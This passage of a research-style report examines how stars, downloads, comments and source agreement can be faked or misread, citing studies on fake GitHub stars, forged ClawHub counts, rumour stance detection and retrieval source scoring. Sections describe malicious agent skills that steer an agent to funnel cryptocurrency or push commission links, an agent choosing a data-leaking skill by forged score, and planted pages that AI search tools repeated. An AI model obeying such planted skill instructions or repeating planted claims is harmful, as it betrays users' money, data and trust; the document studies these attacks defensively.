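Even a count with no fakes may include many people who never used the item. *What's in a GitHub Star?* reports the reasons 791 developers gave for recently starring a project. They could give more than one. Just over half said they liked the project, and 51.1% had starred it as a bookmark. Only 36.7% mentioned that they were using it or had used it. If this is typical, perhaps 370 of every 1,000 people who star a project have used it, and the rest had no chance to notice any harm.

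Downloads seem closer to real use than stars do, but some are automated. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied likes and downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models. They point out that the hub's download counts include automated retrievals. A script that repeatedly fetches the same model can raise the count without anyone examining the model.

The two counts often give different rankings. Among 66,909 models, the rank correlation between total likes and downloads over 30 days was only 0.36. Most models have hardly any likes. When Wu and colleagues required at least two, they excluded 93% of the 967,002 models that had met their age and size requirements.

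Popularity on Hugging Face is related to presentation. The top 10% of models by downloads had a median of 451 words of documentation, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as documentation length, number of files and model size. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it rates the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Good documentation is helpful, but attackers can also write it for their own models.

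One of the 31 features in the study, use of the SafeTensors format, bears directly on safety. Some model files can run code when a user loads them, and SafeTensors avoids this risk. Heavily downloaded models were slightly more likely to use the format, but the difference for likes was negligible. The study didn't test whether popular models are less likely to be malicious.

### Fake stars

Anyone can also buy popularity. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) describes merchants who sell stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. Other people trade stars, and some projects have offered gifts in return for them. All of this breaks GitHub's rules. The buyers include startups that want to impress investors and criminals who want people to download malware.

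To estimate the scale of the problem, He and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which included 326 million stars. StarScout looks for two patterns.

The first is throwaway accounts. StarScout flags an account as suspicious if it has starred only one repository, done at most one other thing there on the same day, and done nothing else on GitHub. A real newcomer who loses interest might do the same, so the program ignores repositories with fewer than 50 such stars.

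The second is lockstep behaviour, in which the same accounts star the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which each repository got stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Strangers are unlikely to do this by chance, but a merchant who uses the same accounts for many customers will find the pattern hard to avoid, because the stars have to arrive by the promised date.

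StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories. Some of those repositories probably had no fake-star campaign, because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. Hao He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having a campaign only if suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all its stars. It also needed at least one month in which it received more than 50 suspected fakes and they made up most of its new stars. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars.

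He et al. tested StarScout on a malware campaign that other researchers had already uncovered. It detected 81% of the campaign's 847 repositories and 76% of its 15,672 accounts. Its recall may be lower for merchants who spread their orders over several months or use more realistic accounts.

He and colleagues could not measure precision in the same way, because the public data doesn't show which stars are genuine. Instead, they checked how many flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub. About 90% were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. This suggests that most of the flagged repositories were involved in something suspicious, but doesn't prove that they bought stars. Even if StarScout were right about 99% of them, it would have wrongly flagged about 180 projects. The researchers say StarScout's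 evidence alone isn't enough to justify punishing anyone.

The site-wide share of fake stars is a poor guide to how much a user can trust the star count on an unfamiliar project, because fake stars were concentrated on repositories that might otherwise have had very few stars. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in any month, but in July 2024, the worst month, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign.

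Most of the flagged repositories were already gone, so He and colleagues inferred their purpose mainly from their names. Many had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers think most of these were malware in disguise. One repository they examined before GitHub removed it posed as a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were suspected fakes. Someone, presumably a victim, had posted a warning on the repository.

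Repositories with fake-star campaigns had little success in more established channels. Only 78 appeared in the available records of GitHub's trending list, and only 229 had links to packages in public software registries. About 70% of those packages had no other package in the registry depending on them.

He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in its new real stars the following month and 0.03% the month after. The first figure is about a fifth of the corresponding figure for real stars. From the third month on, the relationship was slightly negative. This is only a correlation, since a developer who buys stars may also run the project badly, which would put people off later.

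A benefit that lasts less than two months is of little use to a startup, but it may be enough for a criminal, since 84% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days.

He and colleagues suggest that GitHub should give more weight to stars from active users or from developers whose own software depends on the project. This would make large star counts harder to fake, but it wouldn't help with a flaw that genuine users can't see, like the disabled certificate checks on Stack Overflow.

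### Forged downloads on ClawHub

Tests by two researchers on ClawHub, the public hub for OpenClaw skills, showed how easily a false download count could lead to real installations. Around the end of January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do". He told The Stack that he was then able to raise its download count to more than 4,000 because the hub didn't check for repeat downloads by the same person.

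The skill reached the top of the download rankings, and developers in seven countries installed it before O'Reilly ended the test. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, it only displayed a message telling users they had been harmlessly hacked. O'Reilly said OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had responded well and started releasing fixes.

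In March, researchers at the security firm Silverfort found another way to forge the count. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* explains that by then ClawHub limited how often someone could download a skill and ignored repeat downloads within an hour. But the developers had accidentally left a second route to the counter open to the public without either protection.

Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. The skill contained code, disguised as routine usage reporting, that sent the user's name and network domain to the company. Silverfort added more than 20,000 fake downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies.

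This figure counts executions, so if each user ran the skill ten times, there were only about 390 users. The result is still serious, because a criminal could have used the same access to steal passwords or files.

The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose theirs and explained that the skill had the highest score. ClawHub calculated the score partly from how well a skill's description matched the request and partly from its downloads, so the false download count influenced the agent as well as human users. This single demonstration doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. An agent could read a skill's code before installing it, but this one apparently relied on the score.

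Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and the OpenClaw team fixed it in less than 24 hours. The fix makes the download count harder to forge, but the count still isn't a test of safety, because the hidden code would have been just as hard to notice if all 20,000 downloads had been real.

Silverfort promotes its own plugin in the report, which has the agent's language model inspect a skill before installation. Silverfort's interest in the plugin is a reason to want independent tests of it, but not a reason to doubt the flaw, which OpenClaw's developers confirmed by fixing it.

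### What scanning missed

After the first malicious campaigns in February, ClawHub began screening skills with its own scanner, ClawScan, and with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the hub from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked.

Two of the skills installed programs that steal data from Mac computers, using much the same method as the ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub's audit had passed one of the two. A third skill hid its malicious instructions in a file that was too large for many scanners to process. Another security firm, JFrog, had publicly identified this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

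The other two were designed to make money from users' agents. One had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to support the launch of a new token. The operator could buy the token cheaply before the launch and sell when outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. The second, money-radar, claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges, but it told the agent to always recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission.

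ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its five cases can't be used to estimate how many malicious skills remained. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such threats, including a product from Koi, which did the first ClawHub audit.

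Users would have difficulty reporting Money-radar because the agent's advice would look normal. The skill could also change after installation. Each time someone used it, it downloaded a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website, and the publisher could replace that list at any time.

An attacker can also change an item by taking over its publisher's account. O'Reilly told 404 Media that the attacker then inherits all of the original developer's downloads, stars and reputation. A hub could reduce this risk by showing how many people have used a skill since its last update. But the publisher of money-radar could change the advice without updating the skill, so neither that count nor comparing hashes of the skill's files would reveal the change.

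## What user comments add, and what a sentiment score loses

Users can explain in a comment exactly what went wrong with a project, which they can't do by starring it. Popular items attract more comments than people want to read, so developers often reduce them to an average, usually of how pleased the users sound. That average can hide a single comment that reports a serious problem.

### From comments to a number

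A program collects the comments on an item, scores each one for sentiment, gives each a weight and takes the average. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is, often on a scale from −1 to 1. A basic scorer uses word lists, so "great" raises the score and "awful" lowers it. Newer scorers use a trained classifier or a language model. The grade is

G = Σ w(i) × s(i) / Σ w(i)

where s(i) is the sentiment of comment i and w(i) is its weight.

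A comment's weight can depend on its age. If a developer halves the weight every 90 days, a comment from 180 days ago counts a quarter as much as a new one. This helps when the item has changed since people commented on it, but it also reduces the weight of an old warning about a flaw that nobody has fixed.

The weight can also depend on the author's record. *Effective and Efficient Rumor Assertion Over Large-Scale Social Networks (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a rumour detector that looks at news claims whose truth is already known and works out whether each commenter took the right side. It then estimates the commenter's reliability as

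P = (right + 1) / (right + wrong + 2)

A commenter with no record gets a score of 0.5, and one who was right eight times out of ten gets 0.75. A single correct judgement gives 0.67, so one lucky guess doesn't earn a perfect score. An attacker could still earn a high score by agreeing with obvious truths for a few months.

### A patent that scores links by sentiment

Links can express sentiment too, through the text people usually write around them. US patent 10,678,798, *Method and System for Scoring Credibility of Information Sources* (Lijachev and Adamson, 2020), uses this sentiment to grade websites. It modifies PageRank's random surfer to be more likely to follow a link with approving text than one with text such as "this content is wrong".

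Suppose a page has A positive links, B negative links and C neutral ones. The surfer follows each positive link with probability x, each neutral link with probability x/m and each negative link with probability x/n, where n is larger than m. The probabilities must add up to 1:

A × x + C × x/m + B × x/n = 1

For a page with one link of each kind, setting m to 2 and n to 6 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patent uses these three probabilities in an example. PageRank would have given each link a probability of one third.

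A negative link therefore still passes on a tenth of the linking page's influence, so a notorious site could gain standing from people who debunk it. Lijachev and Adamson also suggest a stricter version that computes one ranking from positive links and another from negative links. The sites at the top of the negative ranking are the least trusted, and the system merges the two rankings into a final score.

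The patent uses "sentiment" in an unusual sense, to mean the trust or credibility that a text expresses rather than its mood. To learn how people express trust, the system collects the text around links to reports of events that happened, and separately around links to reports of events that did not. It scores a new link by comparing the text around it with both collections. This should work better than counting cheerful words, but only if people write differently when they link to true reports.

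The final grade combines the link score with a second score based on whether sources already known to be good or bad report the same events. The inventors propose using the system for insurance, credit and trading decisions. The patent reports no test of the system's accuracy.

### Sentiment and stance

Stance is whether a comment supports, denies or questions a particular claim. It can differ completely from sentiment, as these comments show. The first two are invented, and the third comes from a research dataset.

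| Claim | Comment | Sentiment | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The river has flooded the town (true) | "I'm furious. My kitchen is under water and nobody warned us." | Negative | Supports |
| A new pill cures baldness in a week (false) | "Wonderful! This has made my day." | Positive | Supports, if anything |
| A photo shows soldiers back on guard after a shooting | "This photo was taken this morning, before the shooting." | Neutral | Denies |

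An average sentiment score would lower the grade of the true flood report, raise the grade of the false cure and lose the correction to the photo.

Much of the research on stance uses data from RumourEval, a competition held in 2017 and 2019 for programs that judge rumours on social media. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) defines four labels for replies. A reply can *support* the rumour, *deny* it, *query* it by asking for more evidence, or *comment* without helping to settle whether it is true. In one thread from the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, a tweet mentioned ISIS flags. One reply denied that they were ISIS flags, another asked how the person who posted the tweet knew, and a third, labelled as a comment, linked to more news.

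Even people find the labels hard to apply. Annotators' agreement was 81.1% on the tweets that started the threads but only 62.2% on the replies. One difficulty is that people often reply to each other instead of to the original claim. In *RumourEval 2019*, Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues (2019) give the example of "absolutely!", which counts as a denial if it answers someone who has just denied the rumour. When they added threads from Reddit, where discussions run deeper, they used a 51-question quiz to make sure annotators understood this.

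Most replies are of little use in judging a rumour. According to *Measuring What Counts* (2020), 66% of the posts in the first RumourEval dataset and 72% in the second were labelled "comment", the least helpful label for this purpose. Only 7% of the posts in each were denials.

### How well replies predict the truth

There is some reason to expect replies to help. *Measuring What Counts* cites earlier research in which false rumours drew more denials than true ones. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection*, say that threads about false rumours also switch back and forth between support and denial more often. To avoid labelling every reply, they use this link to train a program to recognise stances from threads in which only the rumour itself has a label.

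In the first RumourEval contest, the best teams scored 0.536 for judging whether a rumour was true, below the 0.571 scored by a program that always gave the most common answer. With only 28 test rumours, that is a difference of one rumour. The contest was a weak test of whether replies help, because only one of the five teams in the main version used them to judge the rumour. That team used the shares of supporting, denying and querying replies, and it tied for first place.

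The 2019 edition had 81 test rumours and more teams. Gorrell and colleagues ranked the teams by macro F1, the average of each label's F1 score, which counts rare labels as much as common ones. The table shows the best team at each task and two of the organisers' baselines.

| System | Labelling stance | Judging truth |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 0.223 | 0.224 |
| Extension of the 2017 stance winner | 0.493 | 0.336 |
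| Best team at stance (BLCU NLP) | 0.619 | 0.253 |
| Best team at truth (eventAI) | 0.578 | 0.577 |

The team that was best at labelling stance did little better at judging truth than a program that always gives the same answer. *eventAI at SemEval-2019 Task 7* (Li, 2019) describes the system that won on truth. Its team was the only one that entered on time and beat all the organisers' baselines for truth. The system combined stance with the rumour's content, the credibility of its source and of the users, and the way it spread, so we can't tell from its success how much stance contributed.

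*Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (Gupta, Gorle and colleagues, October 2026) found an even weaker signal in 563 Twitter threads about breaking news, 414 about true rumours and 149 about false ones. The study used a small language model to label the first 15 replies in each thread for stance, emotion and several other qualities, then trained a second program to predict from these labels whether a rumour was true. It always tested this program on events that weren't in the training data.

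When the program used the share of replies with each label, it scored a true rumour above a false one 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the language model's rating of whether each reply was accurate raised the figure to 56.2%. A version that used only the timing and shape of the thread, and none of the wording, reached 53.9%.

Gupta and colleagues also fitted a formula with ten features to all 563 threads. It separated true from false rumours much better, but they measured this on the same threads they had used to choose the features. A developer who sees such a result may think replies are far more informative than they are.

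The study has its own weaknesses. No person checked the language model's labels. Half of the threads had their 15 replies within about 29 minutes, and people who reply to breaking news that quickly often know no more than the person who posted it, so later replies might be more informative.

*Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours on Truth Social, points out that most users of the platform share the same political outlook. Methods that weigh supporting against opposing replies will then find few opposing ones, so a false rumour that fits this outlook may look uncontested.

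### One warning among 500 comments

Someone who has run a program may know something that readers of a rumour do not. Suppose a software project has 500 comments. Of these, 480 are positive, 19 are neutral and one reports that the code steals cryptocurrency wallets. If a scorer gives them 1, 0 and −1, the mean is

(480 − 1) / 500 = 0.958

or about 0.96. Without the warning it would be 0.962. Giving the person who posted it 20 times the normal weight would lower the mean only to 0.89. At normal weight, 154 people would have to report stolen wallets before the mean fell below 0.5.

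The warning should nevertheless decide whether anyone installs the code before checking it. Most of the 480 happy users could not have seen a hidden theft, so their praise says little about whether one took place. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much the single report matters. Assume, as in the ClawHub audit, that 12% of such items are malicious, and that one commenter in 1,000 on a malicious item reports the harm. The chance of exactly one report among 500 comments is then about 30%. If 1% of harmless items also attract one false report, the chance that this item is malicious is

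(0.12 × 0.30) / (0.12 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.01)

which is about 80%. The reporting rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 10% of harmless items attract a false report, the chance falls to 29%. That is still far too high for someone with a wallet on the same computer.

The cryptocurrency-stealing project in the fake-stars study is a real case of this kind. He and colleagues show that its code contained a hidden command that ran a heavily disguised script. The script's name looked like that of a legitimate JavaScript package, so a quick look at the code might not have revealed the theft. The warning was in an issue thread, a public page on GitHub where users report problems, and that thread was better evidence than all 111 of the project's stars, most of which were fake.

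### Fake, deleted and misread comments

Attackers can write comments too. The fake accounts in the fake-stars study rarely opened issues or posted comments, which He and colleagues consider much harder to fake than stars. But their data ends in 2024, and a language model can now write hundreds of varied, plausible reviews at almost no cost. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake consumer reviews, including those written by AI. The rule may deter ordinary businesses, but it is unlikely to deter criminals who spread malware.

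Planted comments can also mislead programs that use replies to detect fake news. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) added misleading comments written by language models to unchanged news items, and every detector they tested got worse. On RumourEval 2019 data, the best earlier detector's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.44, though the test had only 55 items. An attack counted as successful if it made false news pass as real or real news look false, so someone could also use planted comments to discredit an accurate report if the grader trusts comments.

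Tong and colleagues repaired much of the damage by training their own detector on examples of planted comments, which raised its score on the same attacked items from 0.55 to 0.81. They acknowledge that they did not fully test it against comments from language models that were not represented in its training data, and a real attacker could use such a model.

An attacker may be able to delete comments instead of adding them. On GitHub, a repository's administrator can delete its issue threads, so an administrator who planted the malware can remove the victim's warning. In the example with 500 comments, deleting the warning would raise the mean by 0.004, which nobody monitoring the mean would notice. A grader could guard against this by saving comments when they first appear and looking more closely when a warning is deleted.

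Some comments are jokes. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. A sentiment scorer would not have flagged the joke, because it was friendly in tone and offered a solution.

Google responded within days, saying it had limited the use of satire and humour in AI Overviews, improved its detection of nonsensical questions, and restricted the use of posts by ordinary users where they could lead to misleading advice. These restrictions make a repeat less likely, but a system that avoids forum posts will miss some jokes and also some sincere warnings that nobody has published anywhere else.

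### Using comments to find things to check

These failures are a good reason not to average comments, but comments can still be useful. Some make claims that a person or program can check, unlike general praise such as "This tool changed my life". If a comment says "The setup script sends my wallet file to an unknown server", a reviewer can read the script or run it on an isolated computer with a decoy wallet. The result then determines what happens to the item, regardless of whether the commenter was angry, anonymous or new to the site.

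This approach can be useful even when many warnings are false. Suppose a hub has 1,000 items with 500 comments each, and 120 of the items are malicious. With the same reporting rate as before, about 47 of the malicious items would have at least one report of harm. If 10% of the harmless items had a false report, that would add 88 items. A reviewer who tested only the reported items would find 47 malicious ones in 135 tests, compared with about 16 in 135 tests of items chosen at random. The other 73 malicious items would have no reports, so items without warnings would still need a safety check.

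Stance labels are more useful for finding comments a reviewer should read than for predicting directly whether a claim is true. If denials made up 7% of the comments, as in the RumourEval data, a perfect classifier would leave the reviewer about 35 of 500 comments to read. A real classifier would miss some denials, so the reviewer should also search the comments for words such as "malware" and "stolen".

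Gupta and colleagues propose a similar role for replies to rumours. In their design, a program estimates how far a rumour will spread and looks for suspicious patterns in the replies, and a person uses both to decide which rumours to check first. The program also searches for evidence. In a test with 229 claims about COVID-19, it placed a relevant scientific document among its top five results for 74.2% of the claims, but a relevant sentence among its top 20 for only 58.1%. The person would often have to read the document to find out whether the rumour was true.

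## Counting agreement between sources when claims are copied or planted

When a page contradicts a warning in a comment, either may be false, so a program often has to choose between sources that disagree. Counting the sources on each side treats a careful reference site and a careless blog alike, and expert ratings cover too few sites to solve the problem. Truth discovery methods estimate how reliable each source is from the claims themselves.

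### How truth discovery works

Reliable sources tend to make true claims, so a program that knew which claims were true could work out which sources to trust, and vice versa. At first it knows neither, so it starts with a guess and improves it:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer and accept the answer with the highest total.
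3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, and use the scores as the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose five websites list the years in which five buildings in a town opened:

| Building | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1871 | 1871 | 1871 | 1874 | 1880 |
| Mill | 1902 | 1902 | 1912 | 1902 | 1920 |
| Station | 1888 | 1888 | 1898 | 1868 | 1888 |
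| Library | 1925 | 1925 | 1952 | 1915 | 1929 |
| Theatre | 1931 | 1931 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 |

In the first round, A and B give the winning answer for every building except the theatre, where 1913 wins by three votes to two. They match four of the five accepted answers and score 0.8. Each of the other sites matches only two and scores 0.4.

In the second round, the two sites that give 1931 have a total weight of 1.6, and the three that give 1913 have 1.2. The program now accepts 1931, which raises the weights of A and B to 1.0 and lowers the others to 0.2. Another round changes nothing, so the program stops. It has rejected the majority's answer without being given any correct years.

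### Scoring sources for a language model

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts this loop for systems that retrieve documents. Its system, RA-RAG, keeps each source's pages separate, whereas an ordinary system picks the pages most relevant to a question regardless of who published them. For each source, a language model answers the same set of questions using only that source's pages, and the loop compares the answers.

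Language models may give the same answer in different words, so a second program groups answers that mean the same thing. They may also answer from memory instead of from a source's pages, which would credit the source with something it never published. If the pages don't support an answer, a filter replaces it with "I don't know", which the loop leaves out of the source's score. In one test with a reliable source and four unreliable ones that seldom had relevant pages, the system was 53.7% accurate with the filter and 49.0% without it.

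The weights also differ slightly from those in the example. If a question has up to N different answers, a source's weight is N times its score, minus 1. A source that does only as well as picking an answer at random gets a weight of 0, and one that does worse gets a negative weight.

Once the sources have scores, the system starts with the most reliable and works down until it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model had to process by 99.1%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

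To test the method, Hwang and colleagues built nine artificial sources. Each covered 60% of the questions and was right either 90% or 10% of the time. They used 200 questions to score the sources and another 1,400 to test the system. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on one of their three question sets, Natural Questions, as the number of unreliable sources increased.

| Method | 1 unreliable | 3 unreliable | 5 unreliable | 7 unreliable |
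|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| One vote per source | 74.0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 71.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Votes weighted by true reliability | 74.5% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

When almost all the sources were good, the scores made no useful difference. With seven bad sources, they added 23 percentage points, and the estimated weights worked as well as the true ones.

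Two good sources can beat seven bad ones because the bad ones did not work together. For each question, an unreliable source picked its wrong answer at random from nine options. With seven such sources, an average question gets about 1.5 correct answers and 3.9 wrong ones, but any particular wrong answer gets only about 0.4 votes. If the seven had all given the same wrong answer whenever they were wrong, it would have received about 3.8 votes. The loop would have accepted that answer on most questions and then given the highest scores to the worst sources.

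Hwang and colleagues also applied the method to real claims by two politicians and posts by a breaking-news account on X. The program turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and looked for answers through Google News. It estimated that 17.5% of the first politician's claims were true, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated 16.5% true. For the second politician, the program's estimate was 53.9% and PolitiFact's figure was 60.6%. For the X account, the program's estimate was 66.0%, and the researchers' own checks found 73.8%.

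The verdicts on individual claims were right about 95% of the time for the first politician and 93% for the second, but only 79.5% for the X account. A program that called all of that account's posts true would have been right 73.8% of the time. The politicians' claims may have been easier because PolitiFact had already checked them, and some of the news results may have reported its verdicts. There were fewer pages to compare for breaking news, and Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialised topics.

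### Agreement within one set of search results

RA-RAG needs a record of each source's answers to many questions. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each retrieved page without such a record, using how closely the page resembles the others retrieved for the same question.

A program first turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method assumes that there is an ideal true document somewhere among the embeddings, and that each page's deviation from it is unrelated to the other pages' deviations. The expected squared distance between two pages is then the sum of their squared distances from the true document. With three pages, this gives three equations, and solving them gives the first page's distance from the truth:

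a₁ = (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) / 2

Here d₁₂ is the squared distance between pages 1 and 2, and so on. If d₁₂ is 2 and d₁₃ and d₂₃ are both 5, then a₁ and a₂ are both 1 and a₃ is 4. A page's credibility score is 1/a, so pages 1 and 2 each score 1 and page 3 scores 0.25.

There are two ways to use the scores. The first adds a label such as "low credibility" to each page in the prompt. Adila and colleagues do this several times, with scores from different embedding programs, and keep the answer that most resembles the others. The second changes how much attention the model gives each page, which requires access to the model's internal workings. Adila and colleagues compared both with InstructRAG, which makes the model reason about each page's relevance. The table shows accuracy on two of their five question sets.

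| Model | Method | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary retrieval | 43.0% | 59.7% |
| | InstructRAG | 46.4% | 57.9% |
| | CrEst labels | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| | CrEst attention + InstructRAG | 70.7% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | Ordinary retrieval | 45.6% | 55.8% |
| | InstructRAG | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| | CrEst labels | 56.4% | 65.9% |
| | CrEst attention + InstructRAG | 72.5% | 84.7% |
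| Gemma 7B | Ordinary retrieval | 26.6% | 42.7% |
| | InstructRAG | 25.6% | 59.1% |
| | CrEst labels | 22.6% | 73.8% |
| | CrEst attention + InstructRAG | 44.2% | 49.0% |

The combination gave the two Mistral models large gains on these questions. But on Mistral Nemo, CrEst's labels alone did worse than InstructRAG. On Gemma, the best method for one set of questions was among the weaker ones for the other. A developer would have to test the combination on the model they plan to use.

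Similarity is also a rough measure of agreement. Two pages can contradict each other about a politician's birthplace and still have similar embeddings if they differ only in the name of the town. When Adila and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in an increasing share of pages, the altered pages became harder to tell from the intact ones. They acknowledge that if most of the retrieved pages are unreliable, the method may give those pages the highest scores. They consider this rare in practice, but an attacker would try to cause it.

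### Five sources, or one source five times

Both methods assume that sources make their errors independently. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone looks at the sources, and a source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The initial odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and each independent source multiplies them by three. After k sources,

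P(true) = 0.25 × 3ᵏ / (1 + 0.25 × 3ᵏ)

One source raises the probability that the claim is true to 43%, two independent sources raise it to 69%, and five raise it to 98%. If four of the five copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 43%.

Occasional copying also makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose a source working alone makes a claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, but each of the last four sources has a 50% chance of copying the first. Once the first has made the claim, each of the other four makes it 80% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false, so each additional match multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 4/3. Five matching sources now give a probability of 70%.

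A copy can still add evidence. A newspaper that checks a story before repeating it adds some, because it might have rejected a false one, but an automated site that rewrites whatever it finds adds none.

Copying also undermines the result in the five-building example. Site B matched site A every time, as either a second careful site or a copy of A would. If B is a copy and the program drops it, sites C, D and E outvote A on the theatre even after rescoring, and the accepted year returns to 1913.

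### How shared errors reveal copying

Identical wording is the easiest sign of copying to detect. The methods that remove near-duplicates from training data can find it, but they will miss a copy that a language model has reworded. Shared errors are a better clue. Accurate sources usually agree without copying each other, but there are so many possible errors that independent sources are unlikely to make the same one.

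If two sites work independently, each is right 80% of the time, and every question has nine equally likely wrong answers, both will give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.44% of the time. If one copies everything from the other, those figures are 80% and 20%. Copying makes a shared right answer only 1.25 times as likely but a shared wrong answer 45 times as likely. One shared error is therefore about as much evidence of copying as 17 shared right answers.

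Using this clue requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the program is meant to work out. The program can start with questions whose answers are already known, or use a longer version of the loop to estimate the truth and the copying together. It can then count each group of copies it finds as one source.

However, wrong answers are rarely equally likely. In the example, C, D and E might each have swapped the last two digits of 1931 without copying. Sites that use the same language model to write their pages may also share its mistakes without copying each other. A program could wrongly classify these sites as copiers, but it would be correct not to treat them as independent.

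### An invented update spreads

Lily Ray, who writes about search engines, describes what seems to be a real case of copying in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026). When she asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, for recent search news, it described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's search rankings that never happened. Its two sources were articles on blogs run by marketing agencies, and Ray judged both to be AI-written. She found the same story on several other sites, and ChatGPT and Google's own AI search features later presented the update's effects as fact.

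Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article invented the update and automated sites then rewrote it, until AI search tools had several pages to cite. She has not traced who copied whom. If she is right, each copy made the story look better supported without adding any evidence.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar process in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. A few agents had instructions to promote a false claim. They messaged other agents and published articles on a small simulated web. The others searched that web, exchanged messages and kept private notes. Those that accepted the claim published articles supporting it, which other agents could then find as evidence.

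The researchers used 540 invented claims and ten language models. In the worst case, 96.0% of the agents who had no instructions to promote the claims accepted them. Acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped, because the articles and notes remained. It also stayed high when the other agents never published anything, so it did not depend on republishing. Refuting particular claims worked better than giving general warnings in advance, but at best the measures tested reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. The simulated web had background pages on each topic but presumably nothing that directly refuted an invented claim, so the agents had less evidence for judging the claims than they often would on the real web.

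Reputable sites can also repeat invented claims. A French-language article, *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM*, summarises an experiment that its author described on LinkedIn in October 2026. The author spent about $50 generating more than 50,000 pages of made-up statistics and put them on a website with no real organisation behind it. More than 330 other domains linked to the site, including those of Shopify, DHL and several banks, and academic researchers cited it. Someone who found the same figure on a bank's website and in a research paper would seem to have two good sources for it. The author reported these numbers, and nobody has independently verified them.

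### When a single page is enough

An AI search tool may repeat a claim even when no second source supports it. In a test that the BBC reported in February 2026, one of its journalists made up a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and published it on his personal website. The site had few visitors, but within a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not treat the ranking as genuine.

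Ray, who was part of the same investigation, published an article about another made-up Google update, which said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours, and when she asked about the pizza, it connected the made-up detail to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to pick it up.

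These are examples of data voids, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable information. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how often a planted page gets into answers on such subjects. They published one page for each of 56 topics and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when it was on a site that search engines could find more easily. In most of these cases, the model used the page's content and linked to it.

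The models warned the user about only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited. Sceptical questions reduced the success rate slightly. The study found no large difference between models, though it was too small to rule out modest ones. Its questions always included the terms that the campaign's targets would have heard, so the results don't apply to broader questions on the same subjects.

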